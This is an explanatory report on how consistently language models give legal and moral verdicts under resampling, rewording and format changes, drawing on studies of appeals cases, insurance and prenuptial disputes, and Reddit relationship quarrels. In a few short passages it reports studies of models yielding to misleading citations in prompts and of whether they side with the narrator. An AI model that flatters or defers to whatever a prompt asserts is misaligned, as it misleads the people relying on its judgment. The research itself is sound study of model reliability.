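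The 500 questions come from disputes that divided appeals judges, so the instability rates don't describe legal questions in general. Most people who ask a chatbot about an unpaid deposit or a parking fine have an easier question. The test didn't include unanimous decisions for comparison, so it can't show whether verdicts are more stable when the law is clear. A model can still be consistent on cases that divided judges. Claude gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions.

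The summaries probably made the cases seem closer than they were. One side's real brief can be much weaker than the other's, and a judge may decide on a detail in the record that a five-paragraph summary leaves out. o1 had instructions to present each side's best arguments with equal strength, so some of the variation in the verdicts may come from the rewriting. The high agreement between models suggests that o1 did not fully balance the sides, but even partial balancing would push the verdicts towards an even split. Running the same models on the original briefs would help separate the difficulty of the case from the effect of the summary.

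The expert found none of the opposed analyses unsound but did not rank them, so one analysis in a pair may still have been weaker than the other. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also don't report how many pairs the expert read.

These limits affect the rates, but verdicts do reverse at temperature 0. The rates differed almost fivefold among three models on sale at the same time, so they are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 behave. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on those models, although the questions and code are public.

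### Later tests of legal work

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025), a later study of somewhat newer models, describes about 12,000 runs on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each task ran 1,000 times under settings meant to make the output as consistent as possible. Answers that differed only in wording counted as the same, such as "No" and "Unenforceable" when the question was whether a clause was enforceable. The ranges below run from the least to the most consistent model.

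| Type of task | More complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing legal authorities | under 26% | 21–75% |

An answer counted as consistent only if both its reasoning and its outcome matched, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recorded only the outcome. The low percentages therefore do not mean that the winner changed in most runs. The complex tasks also had more parts, which made a mismatch more likely. If a task had ten parts and each came out the same way 95% of the time, all ten would match in only about 60% of runs. The simpler tasks give the figure closest to a reversal rate. On those, even the best performer, Claude Opus 4, reached a different conclusion about once in fifteen attempts.

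At 1,000 runs per task, the study's 12,000 runs cover at most 12 tasks. It therefore measures consistency on each task precisely but gives little idea of how consistent the answers would be for another contract or set of facts. The ordering of the tasks by consistency is more convincing than the exact percentages, because two runs have far more room to differ in an open legal analysis than in a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter.

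Two tests from 2026 repeated legal tasks that don't involve deciding a case. In one, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in the same 50 court judgments twice, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. One run produced 78 issues and the other 83, but only 63 appeared in both. Even for the shared issues, the legal sources listed in the two runs only partly matched. A model that starts from a different list of issues may well decide for a different party.

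The other test had the opposite result. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B answered 30 questions about contracts three times under each of four request set-ups. Its answers never changed when the request stayed the same. Moving from one set-up to the next changed the answers to two, eight and seven of the questions. On four questions it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times, so checking for consistency would not have caught those errors.

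### Grading essays on the law

The steadiest results from leading models of 2026 come from grading bar exam essays. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15 Thai essays on partnership and company law. The graders received the question, the candidate's essay, the official grading rules and a model answer, and gave a score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Each model graded every essay three times at temperature 0, with a different seed each time.

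Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the match between the three rounds with Krippendorff's alpha. If $D_o$ is the disagreement between scores for the same essay, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the essays at random, then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means the scores match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance. Claude 4.6 Opus reached 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. The standard deviation across an essay's three scores averaged 0.00 points for Claude, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

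A score can move by half a point without much consequence, but a verdict cannot move by half. To turn these grades into verdicts, suppose that each essay passed or failed on its own at 5 points. In the main grading round, GPT-5.4 Pro gave 8 of the 15 essays between 4.5 and 5.5, so small movements could have reversed several results even though alpha was high. (The real exam adds up the scores for many essays, which makes such reversals less likely.)

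A grader also has a much narrower task than a judge. The model answer stated which party should win and which provisions decided the point, so the grader only had to compare the essay with it. A model that decides an appeal has no such answer to work from. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the grading rules, agreement between the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and when they withheld the model answer instead, it fell to 0.47. These figures measure agreement between different models rather than between repeated runs of one, so they are only indirect evidence that grades would become less repeatable without the model answer.

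Eight of the models also took the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30, yet when it graded the 15 essays, its scores correlated at 0.75 with those of one of the human examiners. Grading an answer with a key is evidently easier than writing a good one. The format also differed from that of the appeals test, because the graders returned a score and a justification without being told to reason step by step. Two runs therefore had less written analysis in which to diverge before the model gave a score.

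Repeatable grades can also hide disagreement among qualified people. One candidate reached the right result without citing the provision that the reference answer treated as decisive, and the rules did not specify how to grade that omission. One examiner gave the essay 1 point, and the others gave 7 and 8. The three models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, so their scores alone would not have revealed the disagreement. Of 26 models that graded the essays, none consistently adopted the strict examiner's reading of the rules, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider it legitimate.

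### Thirty answers to one judge's question

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit encountered the problem while working on a robbery case. Joseph Deleon had pointed a handgun at a convenience-store cashier, taken the money from the register and left within about a minute. Nothing in the record showed that he had touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a tougher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court and upheld the increase because the court's earlier decisions required it. Newsom agreed that they did, but wrote separately to argue that those decisions had misread the phrase.

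No dictionary that Newsom knew of defined the whole phrase, so Newsom asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning and then asked Claude. When Newsom asked Claude again, it gave a slightly different answer, which in Newsom's words "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". Newsom then asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, starting a new chat every time.

The 30 answers varied in style and detail. ChatGPT's differed in length by a sentence or two, and Claude's in the number of examples. Newsom read them all as sharing the core idea that restraint required tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some object. A law clerk also ran the question on an OpenAI model at temperature 0 and got much the same answer.

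Newsom gave two reasons why the variation no longer troubled him. First, chatbots are designed to vary their answers somewhat, so differences in phrasing do not mean that something has gone wrong. Second, if a researcher could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, their answers would also differ at the margins and share a common core. On this view, that core is the ordinary meaning, and a little variation makes the models look more like real speakers.

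The variation in a model's answers doesn't measure how much real speakers disagree, because it depends on the model's temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike, although the way people use English has not changed. What the answers have in common may still reflect ordinary usage. A reply to Newsom on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy took the variation as proof that the answers are "matters of subjective opinion, not empirical fact". That goes too far, since answers to a well-run survey also vary and are still evidence of what people think.

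Stein and colleagues (2026), who call the published experiments with this kind of interpretation "brittle and frequently arbitrary", distinguish whether a method is reliable from whether it measures what it should. Newsom's repeats address only reliability, and only for one phrase in one wording. Ten runs per chatbot is also a small sample. A chatbot that gave a different core meaning in a quarter of its answers would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten runs.

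The larger difference from the appeals test is that Newsom asked for a definition. He notes in a footnote that other researchers had asked models to apply a phrase to the facts and decide the case. Small differences between definitions can matter when the phrase is applied. Claude's first answer gave "a locked room" as an example of confinement, while its second used the looser "a limited space". The trial judge had found that Deleon restrained the cashier "to the space where he was standing", which fits the looser version better. Newsom did not ask the chatbots whether Deleon had physically restrained this cashier, so the 30 answers do not show whether their verdicts would have agreed.

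## Legal questions asked in different words

Newsom's thirty answers defined a phrase, but a court deciding a dispute must also say whether the words cover the facts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a family had sued a landscaper over a ground-level trampoline in their back garden. The landscaper's insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define. Whether the insurer had to pay seemed to depend on whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping.

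American judges often answer such questions by looking for a word's ordinary meaning, or how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Courts can't run a poll for every disputed word, so they often turn to dictionaries. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) recounts why dictionaries did not satisfy Newsom, who was also a judge in *Snell*. Under one dictionary's definition, landscaping had to be natural, which would exclude walkways and accent lights. Another definition included only work with an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude levelling a yard.

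Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" means, and its definition covered changes to land for "aesthetic or practical purposes". ChatGPT and Google's Bard then both answered that installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. The court ruled against the landscaper on another ground, so the answers did not affect the outcome.

### The case for asking a model

In 2024, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman named the use of language models to interpret contracts "generative interpretation" and recommended it as a practical tool for courts with few resources. A model learns from an enormous amount of text by all kinds of writers, so its predictions may be good evidence of how people use words. It can also read a disputed word in the context of the whole contract, whereas a dictionary defines words in isolation and a judge can choose the dictionary that gives the preferred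 result. Using a model costs far less than a survey, and two parties who can run the same query themselves might settle without going to court. Arbel and Hoffman wanted judges to use the method alongside their own judgment, and said the techniques still needed validation.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models with laypeople on negligence, consent and contracts, and found that certain models reproduced the human patterns even where these depart from legal doctrine. For example, both people and models gave more weight to social norms than to economic considerations when judging negligence. Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputed words from decided US cases. It gave the same answer as the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where that majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as the courts do.

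These are averages over many questions, but a judge needs the answer to one. That answer is poor evidence of what a word means if slightly rewording the question changes it.

### One prenuptial agreement

One of Arbel and Hoffman's own examples shows how this can happen. A prenuptial agreement counted the length of a marriage from the wedding to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to an OpenAI model and found that, for the decisive word of its answer, it assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" and 0.68% to "first".

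Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, ran the same prompt on a later version, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original. The later version favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1. They then looked at other sentences it might have written. As in the florist's case, an early choice of words can decide who wins. "First" was twice as probable as "second" if the answer began "The" and went straight to the choice of filing, but "second" was five times as probable as "first" if it wrote "The date of the" before the choice.

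Grimmelmann and colleagues next reworded the question to offer the two filings as options A and B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet in effect chose option A regardless of the agreement. GPT-3.5 gave A a probability of 91% whether A was the first filing or the second, and Claude 3 Sonnet gave it 96% and 94%, respectively.

A footnote in the article gives less uniform results for further versions of both models. Of the eight versions listed in all, six preferred A in both orders, and the other two, including Claude 3 Opus, preferred the second filing wherever it appeared. The footnote also shows that the spouses' names affected GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The probability that it immediately committed to the second filing was 18% when Jennie filed and Mark had to pay, but 49% when they swapped roles. Otherwise it mostly hedged, so the names seem to have affected how readily it answered more than which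 spouse it favoured.

One dispute can prove that such reversals happen, but not how common they are. That requires many disputes and a fixed set of wordings.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 short insurance disputes to 15 models. In one, a car policy covers "accessories", and the question is whether a damaged GPS device is an accessory. They gave each dispute nine different endings, which changed only how the question asked for a verdict. They did not let the models reason first, and they counted the more probable first word, "yes" or "no" (or A or B), as the verdict.

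For each model and dispute, one verdict was more common across the nine endings. The table uses the trampoline case as an example. The percentages, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often each ending produced the less common verdict.

| Ending of the question | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered by the insurance, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered by the insurance, no or yes? | 13% |
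| Is John not covered by the insurance, yes or no? | 24% |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine endings. GPT-4 accounted for 5 of these, the most of any of the 15 models. But it gave the same verdict under at least seven endings in 125 of the 138 disputes, and about 18% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same dispute.

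Judges would also be unlikely to use several of the endings. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" confuses people too. Without the four endings that caused the most disagreement, GPT-4's answers were all the same for each of 92 disputes, or two-thirds of the total. The average across all the models was still only about one-third.

A habit of always giving the same answer explains some of the reversals better than a change in how a model reads the policy. Purushothama and colleagues compare models with this habit to stopped clocks. A model that always answered "yes" and always picked A would find John covered under five of the endings and not covered under the other four. The version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions, a very small model, split exactly 5 to 4 on 129 of the 138 disputes. With the plainest ending, it found every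 claim covered.

Further training can remove this kind of habit. The base version of the much larger Llama 70B, trained only to predict text, answered "covered" in 83% of disputes when that was option A and in 4% when it was option B. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 32% and 34%. But that version's rate of "covered" verdicts still moved by 46 percentage points depending on whether it was asked to agree that the person was covered or that the person was not covered.

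Purushothama and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 and did not report a noise floor. The omission matters less here than in most studies because the first word of the answer determined the verdict, and shifts of 46 or 79 points are far too large for rounding differences to explain. For GPT-4, which they accessed through OpenAI's service, a few of the closest verdicts might have changed if they had asked again with the same wording.

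### Thousands of paraphrases

Arbel and Hoffman had checked their method on five contract disputes, with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each. For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute, 10,000 in all, and measured how the probability of one answer relative to the other changed from paraphrase to paraphrase. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), an earlier version of Purushothama and colleagues' paper, reports that Choi found models unreliable when the wording changed. The size of the problem differed between models, training methods and ways of turning a model's output into an answer.

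Choi's paraphrases are closer to the way different lawyers might describe the same dispute, and 2,000 of them show in detail how a model's answers are spread. But rewriting a whole scenario can change its substance, and Purushothama and colleagues note that some of Choi's versions altered the wording considerably. If a paraphrase replaces "withdrew her petition" with "abandoned her petition", a lawyer might see a real difference, and a new verdict would not be arbitrary. The nine insurance endings avoid this problem because they leave the facts and the policy unchanged. They also cover 138 disputes, compared with five in Choi's study. Both studies found instability despite their different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that either method alone produced it.

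### Agreement with human readers

A model could answer consistently and still misjudge what ordinary people understand. The insurance disputes came from an earlier survey in which 1,338 American native speakers of English judged the claims, with about 30 answers per dispute. For each dispute, Purushothama and colleagues compared the gap between the model's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" with the share of people who judged the claim covered. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the human answers that a straight-line fit to the model's figures explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

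With the plainest ending, GPT-4's fit was 0.60 and the instruction-trained Llama 70B's was 0.52. None of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27 with any ending. GPT-4's fit was between 0.54 and 0.60 for six of the nine endings, but 0.24, 0.09 and 0.07 for the other three. At its best, GPT-4 predicted the human majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts.

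The 83% is almost the same as the figure from Martínez's study, but the two papers draw opposite conclusions. Martínez compares the model with courts, which also depart from lay opinion. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about one time in six and gives no reliable sign of when. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ over whether to judge the model against the existing method or against the accuracy a litigant deserves.

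Some of the mismatch may come from how people and the model were compared. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people found the claim covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. People were asked whether the policy covered the claim, so they could answer no because paint isn't water. GPT-4 was told to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood", and a bathtub inside a house plausibly is one. The people and the model may therefore have been answering different questions. The human majority is also uncertain in close disputes, since a 60-to-40 split among 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points.

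Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text was ambiguous in eight cases from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, and its answers differed from the court's rulings in four. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, because the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Judges also disagree about how clear a text must be to be unambiguous.

### Averaging, human respondents and newer models

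Defenders of the method can reply that a court could ask the question in many wordings and average the answers instead of relying on one. The prenuptial figures allow a small test of this. For GPT-3.5, averaging the two orders of the options gives about 46% for each filing, so a seemingly confident answer becomes a tie. For Claude 3 Opus, the average is about 95% for the second filing. Averaging is useful here because it distinguishes Claude 3 Opus, which responds to the agreement, from GPT-3.5, which responds to the letter A.

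Averaging works less well when the errors do not cancel. The average also depends on which wordings go into it, and there is no natural list of all the fair ways to ask a question. Adding three more negatively phrased endings to the insurance test would change some majorities. Grimmelmann and colleagues object on related grounds to fixing one format, such as multiple choice. Fixing the format makes the answers repeatable, but it hides the conflict between formats without showing which one measures the meaning of the words. Choi's paraphrases come closest to a large test of averaging, but Choi used them to measure how far the answers spread. Purushothama and colleagues compared each ending with the human answers separately. So neither study shows whether an average over many wordings would match ordinary readers better than the best single wording does.

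People react to wording too. Survey respondents tend to think longer about the first option than about later ones, and some give the answer they think will make them look good. Scher cites both as reasons to be careful with surveys, and they weaken any argument that compares models with a perfectly consistent human reader. But the insurance survey used only one format, so it can't show whether people would have shifted as much as the models across the nine endings. A fair comparison would test both groups on all nine.

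The claim that newer models are steadier has better support. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond text prediction, because Newsom's argument rested on the huge amount of text models learn from. The most developed of them, GPT-4, dates from 2023. In a follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human judgments on similar insurance disputes and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, although they tested fewer variants than the original nine. Its answers still did not agree well with people's judgments. Reasoning therefore seems to make the model less sensitive to wording, but does not ensure that its answers match the ordinary meaning.

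Reasoning may not help when the new wording adds an argument. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested how well models kept to their legal knowledge when a prompt contained misleading citations. On one index, where a higher score means the model kept to that knowledge better, the reasoning model GPT-OSS 120B scored 43.1% and the older Llama 3.1 scored 78.2%. The paper suggests that models trained to reason at length may be more inclined to rationalise whatever the prompt contains. This result does not contradict the one for GPT-5, because adding misleading citations is a much stronger intervention than swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". It is relevant to use in court, where advocates may write the prompts.

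### When each side can choose the question

Litigants, unlike most people who use a chatbot, have a reason to prefer one wording of a question over another. If 10% of the reasonable wordings produce an answer that favours the insurer, a lawyer who tries ten unrelated ones has a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer. With twenty, the chance is 88%. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". In their data, GPT-4 gave each verdict under at least one of the nine endings in 133 of 138 disputes, so both sides could nearly always have found a supporting answer. With only the five less troublesome endings, both sides could have done so in 46 disputes.

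Brandon Waldon, Nathan Schneider and colleagues showed in 2025 that people can deliberately shop for the answer they want. They made small edits to Newsom's own questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" until a model gave the opposite answer. Two hand-picked questions can't show how often this works, but an advocate needs only one wording that produces the desired answer.

Judges already pick dictionaries that support their reading, and Newsom suggested that models could be more transparent because a judge can publish the full question and answer. The other side could then rerun the query, but it would not see the wordings that were tried and discarded, and there are far more possible prompts than dictionaries. A judge can also be selective without meaning to. Newsom wrote that ChatGPT's definition of landscaping matched his own impression. A judge who stops at an agreeable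 answer but rewords the question after a disagreeable one will end up with support for the view they started with.

Disputes over wording would also make the method more expensive, and its main attraction is its low cost. In *AI tools spark debate over insurance policy interpretation*, Tamara Bruno, a lawyer who represents policyholders, predicts that parties may need to hire experts in prompting to explain the results. If both sides have to pay for such an expert in a small claim, they lose much of the money saved by not running a survey.

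## Moral dilemmas resampled, retold and reformatted

When a model changes its verdict on a moral dilemma after a rewording, the change counts against it only if the verdict should have stayed the same. A dilemma usually reaches the model as a story, often told by one of the people involved, and retelling the story can change what the reader learns from it. This is less of a problem with questions about an insurance policy, because the policy stays the same however the question is worded.

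### An early survey

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Nino Scherrer, Claudia Shi and colleagues tested 28 models on short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. They assembled 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. They asked the models to choose a letter, repeat the chosen action or compare the two actions. Each of these three formats listed the actions in both orders, which made six forms of every question. They asked each form five times for the obvious scenarios and ten times for the others.

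Repeating every form of the question made it possible to distinguish two kinds of unsteady model. On the obvious scenarios, some very small models from Google and BigScience were unsure of their answer in every form. Three small OpenAI models were nearly certain within each form, but their choice depended on the form. These three would have seemed very stable if only a single prompt had been resampled.

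On the ambiguous scenarios, most models divided their answers between the two actions. Seven models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, clearly favored one action, splitting roughly 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Google model all strongly favored refusing to assist a mother's suicide. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that carried over to questions without an agreed answer.

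De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, gave the ambiguous scenarios to a small version of Google's Gemma 4. Reversing the order of the two actions changed 14.3% of its verdicts. After they trained it to write better moral arguments, the figure fell to 6.6%. Random sampling may account for part of both figures, because the model ran at temperature 0.7. Its judgment did not improve, though, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

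### Nearly three thousand quarrels

Scherrer's scenarios are neutral and a few sentences long, whereas people who want advice write more and usually have a stake in the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 accounts of this kind posted in early 2025 to r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

Four models judged each unedited post three times at temperature 0.4, and the most common verdict became the reference. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about warm weather. Two retold the story in a different voice. The other six added a sentence that favoured one side. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. The four models judged each rewritten post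 once, which added 129,156 judgments to the 35,268 for the originals.

| Model | Unedited post, at least one of 3 runs differs | Surface edits | Retelling | Persuasive additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

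A surface edit, such as a change in the weather, should not change the verdict, and it almost never did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits changed no more verdicts than asking the same question again would have. That slightly overstates the models' consistency, because the noise floor in the table and the flip rates measure different things.

The two measures can be compared by assuming that a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q = 1 - p$. Three runs then fail to agree with probability $3pq$. A single run differs from the majority of three earlier ones with probability $pq(1 + 4pq)$, which is between one-third and two-thirds as large. The comparable noise floor for the four models together is therefore about 3 to 6%, and the surface edits added roughly 2 to 5 percentage points.

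The effect is small because a remark about the weather gives no reason to blame anyone. The model reaches the same verdict with or without the remark when the reasons in a post clearly favour one person, but when they are nearly balanced, a few new words can change its analysis, much as a different random draw can. The verdicts also changed in each direction about equally often, as they would by chance.

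Rewriting a post changed a model's verdict most often when its verdicts already varied on the unedited post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unedited posts 15 times each, using 14 runs to measure how much the verdicts varied and the other as the baseline for counting changes after rewriting. They estimated that a rewriting of any kind had a 15 to 25% chance of changing the verdict where the 14 runs were almost unanimous, and a 35 to 55% chance where they varied about as much as a 70-30 split.

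### A cup of tea

One post shows that a small amount of text can reverse a verdict. The narrator's girlfriend of three years often became severely anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked for an Earl Grey while the narrator was making tea, the narrator asked if she was sure and gently tried to dissuade her. She was upset, felt judged, and said she would not feel able to talk about it if she became anxious later. The post ended by asking whether the narrator was wrong to question her decision.

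Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The change was meant to help the narrator, but three of the models then blamed the narrator alone. Claude called the narrator "paternalistic", and Qwen used the words "judgmental and unsupportive".

The events over the tea had not changed, so a verdict on the nudge alone should have stayed the same. But the forum is also partly judging what kind of person the narrator is, and the new line is relevant to that. Someone who asks "was I wrong?" after upsetting a partner seems more open to correction than someone who claims to have done nothing wrong. A human reader might also judge the second narrator more harshly, so this reversal is weaker evidence of an arbitrary verdict than a reversal caused by a detail about the weather would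 be.

The same applies to the other persuasive additions. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and a good verdict should take it into account. Sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" caused the largest shift, increasing the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 4.3 points. Lines in which narrators defended themselves also increased it, by 1.9 points, so the reaction to the tea story was typical. The 10.8% flip rate includes both sensible responses to new information and responses to rhetoric, and the study cannot separate them.

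### Why "no one at fault" is the least stable verdict

The models' verdicts changed most often on posts where they had originally blamed no one. That verdict requires finding neither person at fault, so a slightly harsher judgment of either one is enough to change it. A verdict against the other party is more stable, because a model can judge the narrator somewhat more harshly and still blame the other party more. Blaming the other party was also the most common original verdict, at 55.6%, and most verdicts that changed switched to it.

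The exact flip rates are doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate for "no one at fault" as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. They list the higher figure alongside 50.6% for blaming everyone, 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other party. Given how common it was to blame the other party, those four rates imply an overall average of at least 18%, but the reported average is 12.4%. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages because both versions put "no one at fault" first.

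In 58% of the flips, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse, a change that would matter to the person asking. In the rest, the model only redistributed the blame, for example from the narrator alone to everyone. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

### The same story in another voice

Retelling a post changed the verdict about three times as often as a surface edit did. Verdicts changed in 27.3% of cases when Gemini put the story into neutral third-person language and called the narrator "the main person". They changed in 21.3% when the retelling stayed in the first person but dropped all references to the forum and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?"

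The second version kept the first person of the original posts but changed the forum's slang and, in the instructions, the verdict labels. The models judged the original posts using the forum's abbreviations, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole", and the second version using labels such as "At_Fault". The labels differ in meaning, since a guest who knocks over a vase can be at fault without being an asshole. Switching to the third person added only 6 points to the flip rate. Most of the 24.3% may come from the changed vocabulary, although the study did not vary the labels and the narration separately.

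A change of viewpoint could also be a good reason to change a verdict. A first-person account of a quarrel comes from an interested party, who may have left things out. Its wording also shows whether the narrator feels contempt or regret, and a neutral retelling removes those signs. But the events are the same whoever describes them, and the models had only those events to go on. The viewpoint should not matter if the model must accept the story as true and say who acted badly, but it is evidence if the model must work out what probably happened.

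When a neutral voice retold the stories, 1,852 verdicts newly blamed the narrator and 1,254 newly cleared them. If the models had been discounting one-sided testimony, the retellings should have cleared more narrators than they blamed. This does not rule out a reasonable response to viewpoint, because the labels changed as well, but it gives that explanation no support.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on posts where the forum's top-ranked comment said the narrator was in the wrong. Each model responded to the narrator's own account and to a neutral third-person version. Each pair of responses scored 1 if the third-person version drew more blame for the narrator, 0 if it drew less, and 0.5 if there was no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so none favoured the person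 telling the story.

Many verdicts can change even when the average is near 0.5, because harsher and milder changes cancel out. In the older study, retelling changed nearly a quarter of the verdicts, but the net shift towards blaming the narrator was less than 3 points. The newer models may be steadier too, but this score doesn't measure that.

### Changing how the model is asked

Other changes keep the story the same and alter only how the model is asked for its verdict (the elicitation format). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally put their instructions in the same message as the story and asked for the verdict before the explanation. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Neither change adds information about the quarrel, so the right verdict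 is the same in every format.

They conclude that format matters more than any change they made to the stories. But the comparison is uneven, because they chose the posts for the format test so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were split equally among the four kinds of blame. Half of these posts therefore started with one of the two least stable verdicts, "no one" or "everyone", whereas more than half of the full collection started with the most stable one. The same format changes would probably have reversed fewer verdicts in the full collection. The system message also gave shorter definitions of the labels, so the instructions differed in content as well as location. Even so, moving the instructions changed 39% of the verdicts of GPT-4.1, the model with the lowest noise floor, which is too many for chance to explain.

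In a third format, the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge it, and replied with ordinary advice, which GPT-4.1-mini then sorted into verdicts. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. Compared with the usual format, 55% of verdicts changed, but sorting errors probably inflate that figure. On a sample of 59 replies, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one human reader only 48% of the time and with another 56%. It was more reliable on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is better established than the 55% figure. Most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot don't ask for a verdict, and these results suggest that they will hear criticism less often than the forced-choice tests imply.

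### Reasoning models

Written reasoning did little to make these models' verdicts more consistent across formats. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted how often a model gave the same verdict in all three formats that asked for a label. Claude 3.7 did so on 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so on 61.3%, and V3, which shares its base, on 58.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

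The models' reasoning may help explain this. According to an automated reading of 9,819 reasoning texts, in 58% of them the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before weighing both people's conduct. Much of the later reasoning in those texts may only have supported that side. Models also reconsidered their first view more often on the posts where their verdicts varied most. Verdicts matched across formats 37.9% of the time when the model reconsidered in every format and 76.2% of the time when it never did. Reconsidering probably didn't cause the disagreement, since a close case would lead to both.

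Verdicts were much steadier in a later test, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 scenarios three times with reasoning on and three times with it off. Verdicts varied between identical runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict on 1 to 9% of scenarios, little more than repetition alone might produce. Claude's 1% is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because its reasoning averaged only 33 tokens.

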